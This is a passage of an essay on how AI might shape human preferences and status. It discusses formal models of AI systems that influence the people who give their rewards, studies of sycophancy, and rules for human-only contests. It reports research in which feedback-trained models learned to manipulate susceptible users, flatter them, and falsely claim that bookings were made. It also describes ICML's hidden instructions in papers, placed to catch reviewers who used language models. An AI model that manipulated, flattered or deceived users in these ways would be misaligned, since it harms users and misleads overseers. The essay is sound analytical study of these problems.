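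Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that this could happen without any AI trying to spread its values. Until now, a song or a belief could survive only if people made it, liked it and passed it on, which kept culture from straying too far from what people wanted. As AI systems write, summarise and recommend more of what people read, cultural products increasingly have to suit those systems. A style might then spread because some models tend to produce it and others tend to recommend it, even if human readers were only mildly interested.

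In a December 2025 keynote, the AI researcher Beren Millidge took a more hopeful view of a future with very many competing AIs. He pointed out that plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, yet no single species has displaced the rest. When one spreads, others gain by specialising against it. He compared this to coalition politics, in which weaker parties unite against a front-runner, and noted that a party stronger than any one rival may still be weaker than all of them combined. On this view, an AI that began to dominate human taste would give its rivals a reason to promote something else.

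Millidge also argues that kindness, fairness and similar values arose because they help competitors cooperate, so a society of AIs might develop something like them. He lists conditions for this, including roughly equal power, repeated dealings and lasting reputations, but accepts that AIs may not meet them. For example, if one system became far stronger than the rest combined, it would have little need for allies.

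Competition would probably do more to preserve variety than to preserve human taste, since competing plankton do not have to please another species. Rival AIs may also be less varied than they look, since models from different companies made some of the same errors when Strimling and colleagues tested them on social norms. Publishers using such models might promote different novelists but all steer readers towards the same kind of prose.

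## Systems trained on approval and the incentive to change preferences

An AI system could change people's tastes even if nobody at the company that built it wanted that. Suppose a reading app recommends novels, and its developers reward it each time a reader gives a recommendation a thumbs-up. The app can get more approval by finding novels that suit a reader's taste, or by changing her taste so that she likes whatever is in stock. A thumbs-up brings the same reward either way, so training will favour whichever method gets more of them.

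In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke describes the same choice in moral philosophy. We can satisfy a preference by changing the facts to fit it, or by changing the preference to fit the facts. Zinke argues that the second sometimes seems morally right. Helping an injured dancer to want a different career might be an example.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model of the problem. They started from the Markov decision process, a standard description of an agent that acts step by step to collect a score, and let the person who gives the score change. Their model has five parts:

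- *S* is the set of states the outside world can be in, and *s* is one of them.
- Θ is the set of states of mind the person can be in. Each one, θ, covers everything that affects the person's judgement, including preferences, beliefs and moods.
- *A* is the set of actions the AI can take, and *a* is one of them.
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) is the probability that action *a* moves the world from *s* to *s*′ and the person from θ to θ′.
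- *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′ | θ) is the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to the AI for taking action *a* and moving the world from *s* to *s*′.

The AI's horizon, *H*, is the number of steps it plans for. People can also score actions for times when they would be in a different state of mind. For example, a sober person can object to a friend handing them the car keys later, when they will be drunk and asking for them.

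In the main example, an AI chooses what to show a man called Bob. If it shows him conspiracy theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he stays as he was or goes back to it. The outside world has only one state, so only Bob changes. He scores the AI's actions like this:

| | AI shows conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | −100 | 10 |
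| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose developers train the AI to get the highest total score over *H* steps, with Bob scoring each action according to his preferences at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward, and think recommendation systems that learn from clicks optimise something close to it. Bob gives the first conspiracy video −100 because his preferences have not yet changed. He gives each of the other *H* − 1 videos 100. The total is −100 + 100(*H* − 1), or 100(*H* − 2).

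| Horizon | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

When the AI plans over more than two steps, it does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where an AI can permanently switch a person from one state of mind to another. If the person's long-run average score after the switch can be higher than any the AI could get without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will make the switch.

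If Bob really hated the idea, his first score should arguably be much lower than −100. With a horizon of 100 steps, any first score below −8,900 would protect him. But Bob the conspiracy theorist could then raise his scores to cancel that out, and his old self could lower the first score further. Adding up the scores only makes sense if we can compare the feelings of the two versions of Bob, and philosophers disagree about whether we can.

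Giving the AI a shorter horizon would save Bob, but a system that looks only one step ahead will always choose clickbait, which gets a good score immediately and makes users distrust the service later. A system that looks further ahead may avoid it, which is partly why YouTube tried longer horizons.

### Whose judgement should count

The AI could instead follow Bob's original preferences for the whole period. It would then never show him conspiracy theories if he started in his natural state, but always show them if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers recorded his preferences. If he later lost interest by chance, it would draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every year might not help, because if the AI had kept him in his old state of mind, he would ask for more of the same. An app that locked in the literary taste of 2026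 would similarly counteract the boredom with old winners that normally leads readers to change their standards.

Serving someone's original preferences can also change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt the case of a reluctant poet that the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed in 1984. In their version, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. If it does, he becomes a poet and hates it. An AI that acted on his original ambition would keep him writing, although as a poet he would score every step at −10.

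A third character, Diana, is tired and scrolling on the sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. After exercising, she is glad of the nudge and wants the AI to nudge her whenever she is tired, even though she knows she will object at the time. Her scores match Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers could give an AI. The table shows what the best policy under each objective would do if Bob starts in his natural state, Derek is not yet a poet and Diana is tired.

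| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Convert him | Leave him alone | Nudge her |
| Final | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Convert him | Push him until the last step | Nudge her |
| Initial | The person's at the start, applied to every step | Leave him alone | Push him | Leave her alone |
| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have developed without the AI | Leave him alone | Push him | Leave her alone |
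| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the AI must not alter how it develops | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |
| Myopic | The person's now, applied to the next step only | Leave him alone | Push him | Leave her alone |
| Privileged | That of one state of mind chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Everyone the person could become, each of whom must find the AI at least as good as no AI | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |

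The final-reward objective is even more permissive than the real-time one. It ignores Bob's early objections, so the system is rewarded for changing his preferences even if it plans only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, because people judge an answer after it has already affected them.

The natural-shifts objective avoids some lock-in, since people often change by themselves. But a system using it cannot aim for anything better than how the person would have developed anyway, and it still pushes Derek, who was ambitious before the AI. A myopic system also pushes Derek, chooses clickbait, and keeps Bob supplied with videos if he is already a conspiracy theorist. The privileged objective works well for Bob if the designer picks his natural state, but then the designer decides which version of Bob is right.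 Even a sensible choice may not be enough, because an AI that served Derek's ambition would make him miserable.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposals, the constrained and ParetoUD objectives, can instead restrict the AI too much. Under the constrained objective, a tutor could not lead a pupil to care about poetry unless the pupil would have done so anyway. ParetoUD allows the AI to influence people only if every version of them would be at least as well off by that version's own standards. This would permit some teaching, but the AI may be unable to act at all whenever the versions disagree strongly.

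The examples prove that each objective can fail, but not that it often does. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI knows everyone's possible states of mind and how they change, but real developers would have to estimate both.

### What models have learned from feedback

Experiments with simulated users have confirmed that ordinary training can produce such behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small language model that its developers had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and in effect gave the model's answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on this feedback and repeated the process several times.

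The model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and to agree with extreme political opinions. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the risks. In one experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded bad advice. The model learned to target them using hints about their character, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

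A booking assistant in the same study came closest to changing what people want. Its booking tool always failed, and because users gave it bad ratings when it admitted this, it learned to claim that it had made the booking. When the researchers had another model filter such conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying and began talking users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. In Zinke's terms, it tried to change the preference because it could not change the facts to fit it.

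Simulated users are not good evidence of how real people would react. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied real people chatting with Meta's AI assistant. Users can put a heart on a message they like, and about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers fitted a preference model to predict hearts, then trained versions of the assistant partly on its predictions. Each version received at least a million prompts.

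| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

(The weights for helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 throughout.)

The assistant became more cheerful, and the number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship advice and companionship. It also learned that people tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, and the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who weren't leaving. The goodbyes raised approval without changing users' preferences, and probably without pleasing them much.

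OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o led ChatGPT to flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI released it.

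Researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree sycophancy. It differs from what happened to Bob, because a flatterer gets approval by agreeing with a person's existing views. Flattery may strengthen those views, but it doesn't need to replace them.

Training on approval is also not the only cause of sycophancy, and may not be the main one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small models whose developers publish every stage. The models first learn to predict ordinary text, then to imitate example answers, and then learn from comparisons between better and worse answers. Some have a further stage. One test counted how often a model giving advice validated the user's feelings, avoided clear guidance or accepted the user's assumptions.

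| Model | After ordinary text | After example answers | After comparisons | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41% | 77% | 74% | 75% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 48% | 75% | 74% | 74% |

Most of the increase in sycophancy came from the example answers. Across three tests and three models, training on comparisons raised it in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. This is good evidence against blaming the comparisons alone. But approval may still have had an indirect effect, because developers often get example answers from existing models, and those models may have learned to flatter from people's ratings.

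In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that the answer people preferred was only slightly more likely to be the more agreeable one in three large collections of comparisons. The share of cases where the preferred answer was more agreeable exceeded the share where it was less agreeable by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. This difference was often largest where the user was right and the model should have agreed. But when users made unjustified moral claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two answers. In a collection designed to capture diverse values, it was −2.3 points, so people slightly preferred to see such claims challenged.

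So people do not always reward flattery. Whether they do depends largely on whom developers ask and what they ask them to judge. The GPT-4o update and Meta's experiment both used quick reactions from people during their own conversations. Those people were in a similar position to a reader who taps a heart after an app praises her taste in novels, unlike a critic paid to compare two reviews of someone else's book.

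### What developers changed, and whether it worked

OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users liked the model. It had earlier said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would also give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In Carroll and colleagues' model, that would help with clickbait, whose drawbacks appear later, but it would strengthen the incentive to convert Bob, whose satisfaction comes later.

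OpenAI reported significant advances in minimising sycophancy when it released GPT-5, but the problem persisted in 2026. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots in September 2026. Every model gave more reasons for what the user was already inclined to do than against it. The study found no trend towards more sycophancy over time, which is mildly reassuring given how hard companies work to make their products appealing.

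Meta's researchers limited the unwanted goodbyes by putting less weight on hearts. With a weight of 0.1, they saw no repeated goodbyes, although goodbyes were still almost three times as common as before, and they lost about two thirds of the gain in hearts. Williams and colleagues had less success with adding safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, their model kept manipulating users, though it did better on safety tests.

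Features that people like can make the problem worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that giving a model a profile of the user just before a question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth increased wrong answers by about 8 percentage points, and by about 11 when users stated a belief.

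Developers can also overcorrect by making models too resistant to users' views. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing users' influence on a model can make it less reliable, because users are sometimes right. A model that never changed its advice when a novelist disagreed would be as useless to her as one that always did, since she might have a good reason for breaking a rule it had recommended.

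These experiments give strong evidence that models learn to exploit whatever produces approval, but much weaker evidence that they learn to create new preferences. The closest example is the simulated travellers who lost interest in New York. Lasting changes in taste would take more time, and the training in these studies rewarded single answers or very short conversations. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to increase harmful behaviour. Better methods for training on long conversations would remove that obstacle, and companies have commercial reasons to develop them.

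### When a changed preference is a person's own

Suppose an AI teaches Bob to want conspiracy videos, and he comes to sincerely value them. If human-defined value is just the worth something has because people want or honour it, the videos' value is still human-defined, because Bob is a person and he wants them. But this definition makes the claim that AI cannot take over human values almost empty, since the claim would remain true even if an AI had chosen every one of those values.

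Defenders of the claim presumably mean that people's values are their own in some stronger sense, which Carroll and colleagues' formulas cannot capture. Bob's case and Diana's have the same scores and probabilities, so a formula that uses nothing else must treat them alike. Anyone who thinks an AI should leave Bob alone but get Diana off the sofa needs a reason beyond those scores and probabilities.

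One possible test is whether people would endorse the preference after reflection. Diana might well decide she is glad to be someone who exercises. But Bob would probably approve of his new beliefs too, because he would be reflecting with a mind the AI had already changed. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more demanding standard, which is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. A fully informed Bob would presumably reject the conspiracy theories. But nobody can put Bob in that position, so someone else would have to guess what he would say.

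Another test is how the preference arose. The philosopher Jon Elster studied people who, without noticing, stop wanting what they cannot have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes out of his reach are sour. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees that this undermines autonomy and argues that it does so because the influence is covert. It works only while the person is unaware of it, so the person has not really decided what to want. By this test, a reader's new opinion of a novel is her own if an AI persuaded her with open arguments, but her impatience with long novels is not her own if an app caused it by quietly hiding them from her.

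Much of human taste comes from influences people don't notice, which makes the test difficult to apply. People often love the music of their teenage years without knowing why, but few would agree that this means the love isn't their own. The test may still be useful if we treat it as a matter of degree and ask how easily the person could have noticed the influence and looked at the alternatives.

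A third test is whether the earlier self would have accepted the change. This protects Bob, who objected from the start. But it would also let Bob veto a change if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, and let Diana veto one while she is tired. People are often bad judges of tastes they have not yet acquired. Someone who finds opera ridiculous might refuse to become a fan, and later be glad that a friend ignored the refusal.

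Even if we could establish which preferences are a person's own, we might not know which of them to satisfy. Derek wanted to be a poet before he used the AI, and he came to dislike a poet's life by living it. If the AI encouraged him openly, both preferences are his own by Colburn's standard, but his earlier self would accept the encouragement and his later self would regret it.

Advertising and education changed people's preferences long before AI did. A test that ruled out every influence on preferences would rule out schools as well as Bob's AI. The table applies the three tests to some ordinary examples.

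| Influence | Endorsed after reflection? | Did it arise openly? | Accepted by the earlier self? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An advertisement that describes a novel | Usually | Yes | Usually |
| An advertisement that shows a glamorous actor holding the novel | Doubtful | Not if she doesn't realise why the book appeals to her | Doubtful |
| A literature course that an adult chooses | Usually | Yes, if the teacher gives reasons | Yes |
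| Compulsory literature lessons | Often, but years later | Partly | Often not |
| Conspiracy theories shown to Bob | Only by the converted Bob | Not if the AI hides what it is doing | No |

Most people accept compulsory schooling even though it does badly on the third test. This may be because people endorse it once they are adults, or because parents and voters can see what schools teach and argue about it. The second reason would not apply to an app that adjusted each reader's taste in private. An advertisement with an actor is a borderline case on all three tests, which fits people's mixed feelings about advertising.

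Of the three, the test of how a preference arose seems the most useful for the dispute about AI. People can endorse almost anything on reflection once the influence on them has gone deep enough, and their earlier selves would block many changes that they are later glad of. An outsider could at least investigate whether an influence was open.

Systems trained on approval may often fail this test even when their developers are honest. Han and colleagues read their assistant's answers and ran software that rates the tone of text, and found that the assistant had become more cheerful. They warn that this approach would miss subtler changes, which are especially hard to interpret because users define the reward. If an app trained this way gradually changed a reader's taste in novels, its developers might not be able to tell her how, because they might not know.

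## Contests reserved for humans and how they are enforced

Readers who would dislike a machine winning the novel prize could ask the trustees to exclude machines. The prize would then be a human-only contest, whose rules admit only people, or only work made by people. Such a rule could protect human status however good machines became, but only if people still cared about a contest that excluded the strongest competitor, and if the organisers could tell whether a person had done the work.

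### Chess after Deep Blue

Garry Kasparov recalls in *Deep Thinking* (2017) that he used to wonder what would happen to chess once a machine could beat the world champion. "Would people still play chess at all?" he asked. He also thought sponsors and journalists might lose interest in human matches.

Kasparov proposed that people and machines play as teams, and for a while such teams were the strongest players in the world. In 2005, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines. They finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers, and Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at directing their programs. But the programs kept improving. In 2017, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, then a leading chess program, without losing any. A human partner now probably adds nothing to such a program.

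Ordinary human chess has done far better than the teams. At the end of 2022 the New York Times reported that chess was at its most popular since the 1972 world championship match. Chess.com passed 100 million registered members that December and 200 million in 2025. Those figures overstate the number of players, since people forget old accounts and open new ones. The pandemic and the TV drama *The Queen's Gambit* also caused some of the growth. Still, many millions took up chess when a free phone app could already beat the world champion.

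So people can go on honouring human achievement long after machines have surpassed it, but they may not do so in every field, because chess has two unusual advantages. Nobody needs chess moves outside the game, so a machine's better moves don't make a person's useless. Two players can also start a new game, however many games machines have already played. Arithmetic had neither advantage. Observatories and armies once employed people called "computers" to do calculations. Mental calculators still hold a world cup, but few people know who wins it.

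Competitors may also lose motivation even if their audience stays. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, lost 4–1 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016 and later retired. "I could no longer enjoy the game," he told the New York Times in 2024.

### What hard work used to show

Chess spectators can watch the players, but in most fields people judge ability from finished work. That work is informative only if less able people could not have produced it. Economists call such work a costly signal, meaning an act that shows a hidden quality because people without that quality would find the act too hard to be worthwhile. In Michael Spence's classic 1973 model, education is the signal and employers are the audience.

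Suppose recognition as a good mathematician is worth 10 points, and writing an impressive paper takes time and effort worth 6 points to able people and 14 to others. Able people gain 4 points overall by writing one. Others would lose 4, so they don't try, and anyone who sees such a paper can infer that its author is able. If AI reduces the time and effort to 1 point for both groups, everyone gains by writing a paper, and readers can no longer infer that the author is able.

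| | Able person's gain | Other person's gain | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper without AI | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 14 = −4 | Only the able |
| Paper with AI | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Everyone |
| Paper with AI, plus a talk | 10 − 1 − 2 = 7 | 10 − 1 − 12 = −3 | Only the able |

Readers would presumably notice and give each paper less credit. If half the authors were able, readers might halve the recognition to 5, but a paper would still take only 1 unit of effort, so authors would keep producing papers in large numbers.

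The signal works when the reward is more than the cost to able people and less than the cost to everyone else. Organisers can restore it by adding a task that is still much harder for people without the ability. The last row of the table adds a talk, which costs 2 for someone who understands the paper and 12 for someone who must first learn the subject. Organisers could also demand much harder papers, as long as able people were still better than others at producing them with AI.

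### Mathematics loses its signal

Something similar happened in mathematics and theoretical computer science in 2026. Etingof and Gerovitch report in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that language models can produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no help from a mathematician. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire thinks that someone who is not a high-level mathematician can now use AI to produce the equivalent of a good doctoral thesis in a few weeks. He describes the thesis as part of a "sorting machine" in *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine* (2026).

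Established researchers lost something too. In October, OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the AI's paper impossible to read without AI help, though she could also imagine mathematics becoming "heavenly if you have vision", with the checking left to machines.

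In November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude for about six weeks to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer-checked code. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a mathematician in Italy who had spent nearly 12 years on the problem rushed out an unfinished manuscript at almost the same time.

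Mathematics differs from chess because a theorem needs proving only once, and much of a mathematician's standing comes from having proved it first. If a machine had already proved the Riemann hypothesis, barring machines from conferences would not let a person prove it first. People could still find shorter or clearer proofs, but mathematicians would have to learn to value that work as much as they used to value being first.

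Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked young mathematicians how they felt about all this. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, gathered 268 anonymous answers from graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, gives the main results:

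| Subject | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | About 70% said it had fallen | 9% said it had risen |
| Getting a tenured job | 76% expected it to be harder | 7% expected it to be easier |
| Motivation for research | 77% felt less | 10% felt more |
| Using AI for research | 55% disliked it | 31% liked it |

When asked how they would feel if AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 respondents chose "very unhappy" and 6 chose "very happy".

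These answers may overstate people's pessimism. The questionnaire began as a small survey within one department and spread from there, so worried people may have been more likely to reply, and those who reported a lower chance of staying may have meant only a slightly lower one. The answers may also understate pessimism now, because nearly everyone replied before OpenAI's October release, and everyone replied before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

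Many of the respondents were paying for the technology they disliked. DeepTech reports that more than 60% of those who used AI in research bought subscriptions with their own money, and about 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the top version of ChatGPT. They seem to have paid mainly because they feared falling behind in the race to publish. This is a real case of the two novelists' race, in which each person buys help because the others have it.

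### Limits on volume

Organisers first noticed that the signal had stopped working when the number of papers surged. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap. Submitters may also have no more than three active submissions at once, and rejected papers count towards the total (Avasthi, 2026).

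Submissions rose again in October, to about 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit of two papers a month still allows 24 a year, more than most people write, so it could only restrain the most prolific. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) also pointed out that the limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to every author, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting.

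Avasthi objects that the limit makes the amount of science entering the record depend on how much time volunteer moderators have, even though researchers with AI can honestly get from a question to a result in days. The objection is fair, because the cap treats good and bad papers alike. In the numerical example, a cap leaves the cost of each paper at 1 for everyone, so readers get fewer papers but still can't tell which authors are able.

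Lindebaum (2026), in *Journals should cap each author's submissions*, argues for limits on volume anyway, because journals cannot police a ban on AI-assisted papers.

### Asking people to explain their work

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference where acceptance helps make a young researcher's reputation. Its rules for 2027 allow AI to do much of the work, but every listed author must be human and take responsibility for the paper. Authors must also disclose any substantial use of AI. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each person may appear on at most five.

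According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee worried about authors who solve important problems with AI and then cannot answer basic questions about them, so it asked for a video explaining each paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* set the length at 20 to 30 minutes. An author must appear on screen and give the talk personally, though AI may help with the slides. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

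The video is the extra task in the last row of the table. An author who understands a proof can record a talk about it in a day, while someone who only prompted a model might need months of study first. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), makes a similar case for the video and notes that faking one of an author was still prohibitively expensive. It also raises the concern that reviewers may mark down non-native English speakers. That would also spoil the signal, because the talk would then disadvantage some able people too.

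The previous two conferences each drew about 800 submissions, and the committee had thought 1,200 to 1,600 reasonable for 2027. STOC's public list contains 1,665. The rules evidently did not prevent a large increase, though nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without them. Watching every video once would take at least 555 hours, and the committee does not require reviewers to watch any, so some authors who don't understand their papers will probably go undetected.

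Universities have more to lose from a bad hire than conferences do from a bad paper, and they choose among fewer people. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, describes how the evidence they usually rely on is failing. Theorists list authors alphabetically, so a paper never showed who had done most of the work. Researchers will be less honest about their use of AI once jobs depend on what they disclose, and some recommendation letters now appear to be written by AI.

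Fortnow quotes a statement by a group of theory faculty that recommends two changes to hiring. Committees should consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones, and should test how well the candidate understands them, for example in a blackboard talk. The first change removes any career reason for an applicant to write a fourth new paper, however little effort it takes. The second matters more, because limiting the number of papers does not establish whether a machine wrote the three that count.

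The July 2026 cutoff is a judgement about when papers stopped being good evidence of ability. Older papers still count in full because the AI of the time could not have written most of them. That seems reasonable, but it favours people who already had a reputation over, for example, a student who began a doctorate in 2026 and has no older papers.

Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, points out that many European hiring committees and funders, including the main German and Dutch research funders, already judge people on a few chosen papers. The practice is far from universal, though. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, urges organisations not to wait for one another, and expects small conferences and journals to be able to change fastest. As with any convention, the benefits depend on others adopting it. A student who spends a year learning to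 explain mathematics well will benefit only if hiring departments have come to value that skill.

AI may even run the tests, and so help decide which people deserve status in a contest it cannot enter. A computer science journal's editor is developing a system to question authors about their submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers submitting AI-assisted papers they 'don't understand'* (2026). Fortnow thinks an AI interviewer could check a candidate's understanding but suspects departments would be uneasy about using one.

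Explaining a proof shows that someone understands it, not that they found it. A good student could study a machine's proof for a month and then answer every question about it. Etingof and Gerovitch would not mind, because they want mathematicians to move away from an "ownership culture" based on who proved what first and to honour understanding, judgement and communication. If the profession follows them, it will have changed its standard after a machine met the old one, which defenders of the claim say people can always do. But machines may explain mathematics well too, and STOC has to forbid them to give the talk. People would then keep their place partly because of a rule, rather than because machines cannot meet the new standard.

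### Award rules, and work that got past them

Arts awards differ in how much AI they allow. The Grammys require meaningful human authorship but accept recordings that include some AI-generated material. In April 2025 the academy that awards the Oscars said that AI tools would neither help nor harm a film's chances, and in 2026 it added that people must perform the acting roles and write the screenplays. The Nebula Awards for science fiction are stricter. In December 2025 their organisers excluded any work written wholly or partly by a language model, after writers protested against a draft rule that would have accepted such works if the author disclosed the model's use.

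A strict rule can penalise the wrong people. New Zealand's Ockham book awards disqualified two books of fiction in November 2025 because their covers included AI-generated images. The authors had written the books themselves, and the publishers had commissioned the covers before the rule existed.

Judges and listeners have honoured AI work without realising it. The German artist Boris Eldagsen won a category of the Sony World Photography Awards in 2023 with an AI-generated image, then refused the prize and said he had entered to provoke a debate. In 2024 the novelist Rie Kudan won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's most prestigious, and afterwards said that about 5% of her winning book came word for word from ChatGPT. She kept the prize and later explained that the sentences were the replies of an AI in the story.

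In 2025 a band called the Velvet Sundown attracted more than a million monthly listeners on Spotify before its creators admitted making the music with AI. A song by a singer called Jacub became a hit on Spotify in Sweden, but the country's official music chart excluded it in January 2026 because it was mainly AI-generated. The song's producers replied that they had used AI as a tool and that people had controlled the process.

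Eldagsen, Kudan and the band's creators all disclosed their use of AI themselves, so these cases are little evidence of how often AI work wins undetected. They do show that experienced judges can admire such work when they believe a person made it, but not whether the judges would have admired it as much had they known. The decisions in Sweden and New Zealand suggest that some organisers would not want such work to count.

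### How well people and software detect AI

Studies of detection reach different results depending on who was judging and how the text was made. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, showed 300 articles to five people who often used language models for writing. The group's majority verdict was wrong about only one article. Most people do much worse with music. In a 2025 survey of 9,000 people for the streaming company Deezer, 97% could not correctly sort three tracks into AI-generated and human-made.

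Familiarity with an author's work may not help readers tell it from AI writing. The novelist Vauhini Vara had an AI model write passages for her unpublished novel and sent two of them, with two of her own, to seven readers who knew her work well. None of the seven identified more than half correctly. The test was tiny, but such readers might be expected to notice the difference.

Whether software can detect AI writing depends heavily on how the model was trained. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared two ways of imitating well-known authors. Detection software flagged 97% of the results from a commercial model given only instructions and examples, but 3% of those from a model trained further on an author's books. Detectors evidently recognise the usual style of chatbots, and someone trying to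 win a major prize would have good reason to avoid that style.

Setting a trap can work better than judging a review by its style. In 2026 the organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, caught reviewers using language models after they had agreed not to. The organisers had put instructions in the papers, invisible to human readers, that told any model to include particular phrases in its review. A reviewer would hardly ever use those phrases by chance, so when they appeared, the organisers knew that the reviewer had given the paper to a model. They rejected nearly 500 papers that these reviewers had submitted to the same conference. But the trap catches only careless people, and it may catch fewer now that they have heard of it.

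Ordinary detectors sometimes flag innocent authors, and the share of flags that are wrong depends on how common cheating is. Suppose 12 of the 120 novels contain AI text, and a detector flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It will flag about 11 guilty authors and one innocent one. If only two of the novels contain AI text, it will still flag about one innocent author, but fewer than two guilty ones. Around two in five of the flagged authors will then be innocent, so the trustees could hardly disqualify a novelist on that evidence alone.

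### Other ways to prove who did the work

Watching people work is more reliable than examining the result. Chess officials search players with metal detectors and sometimes delay the broadcast of moves so that an accomplice cannot feed them into a computer in time. In 2019, officials at a tournament in Strasbourg caught the grandmaster Igors Rausis with a phone in the toilet during a game. Supervision is harder for a novel, which may take three years to write, than for a chess game, which lasts a few hours. The trustees could set a supervised writing test instead, but it would favour people who write well quickly over the many good novelists who need more time.

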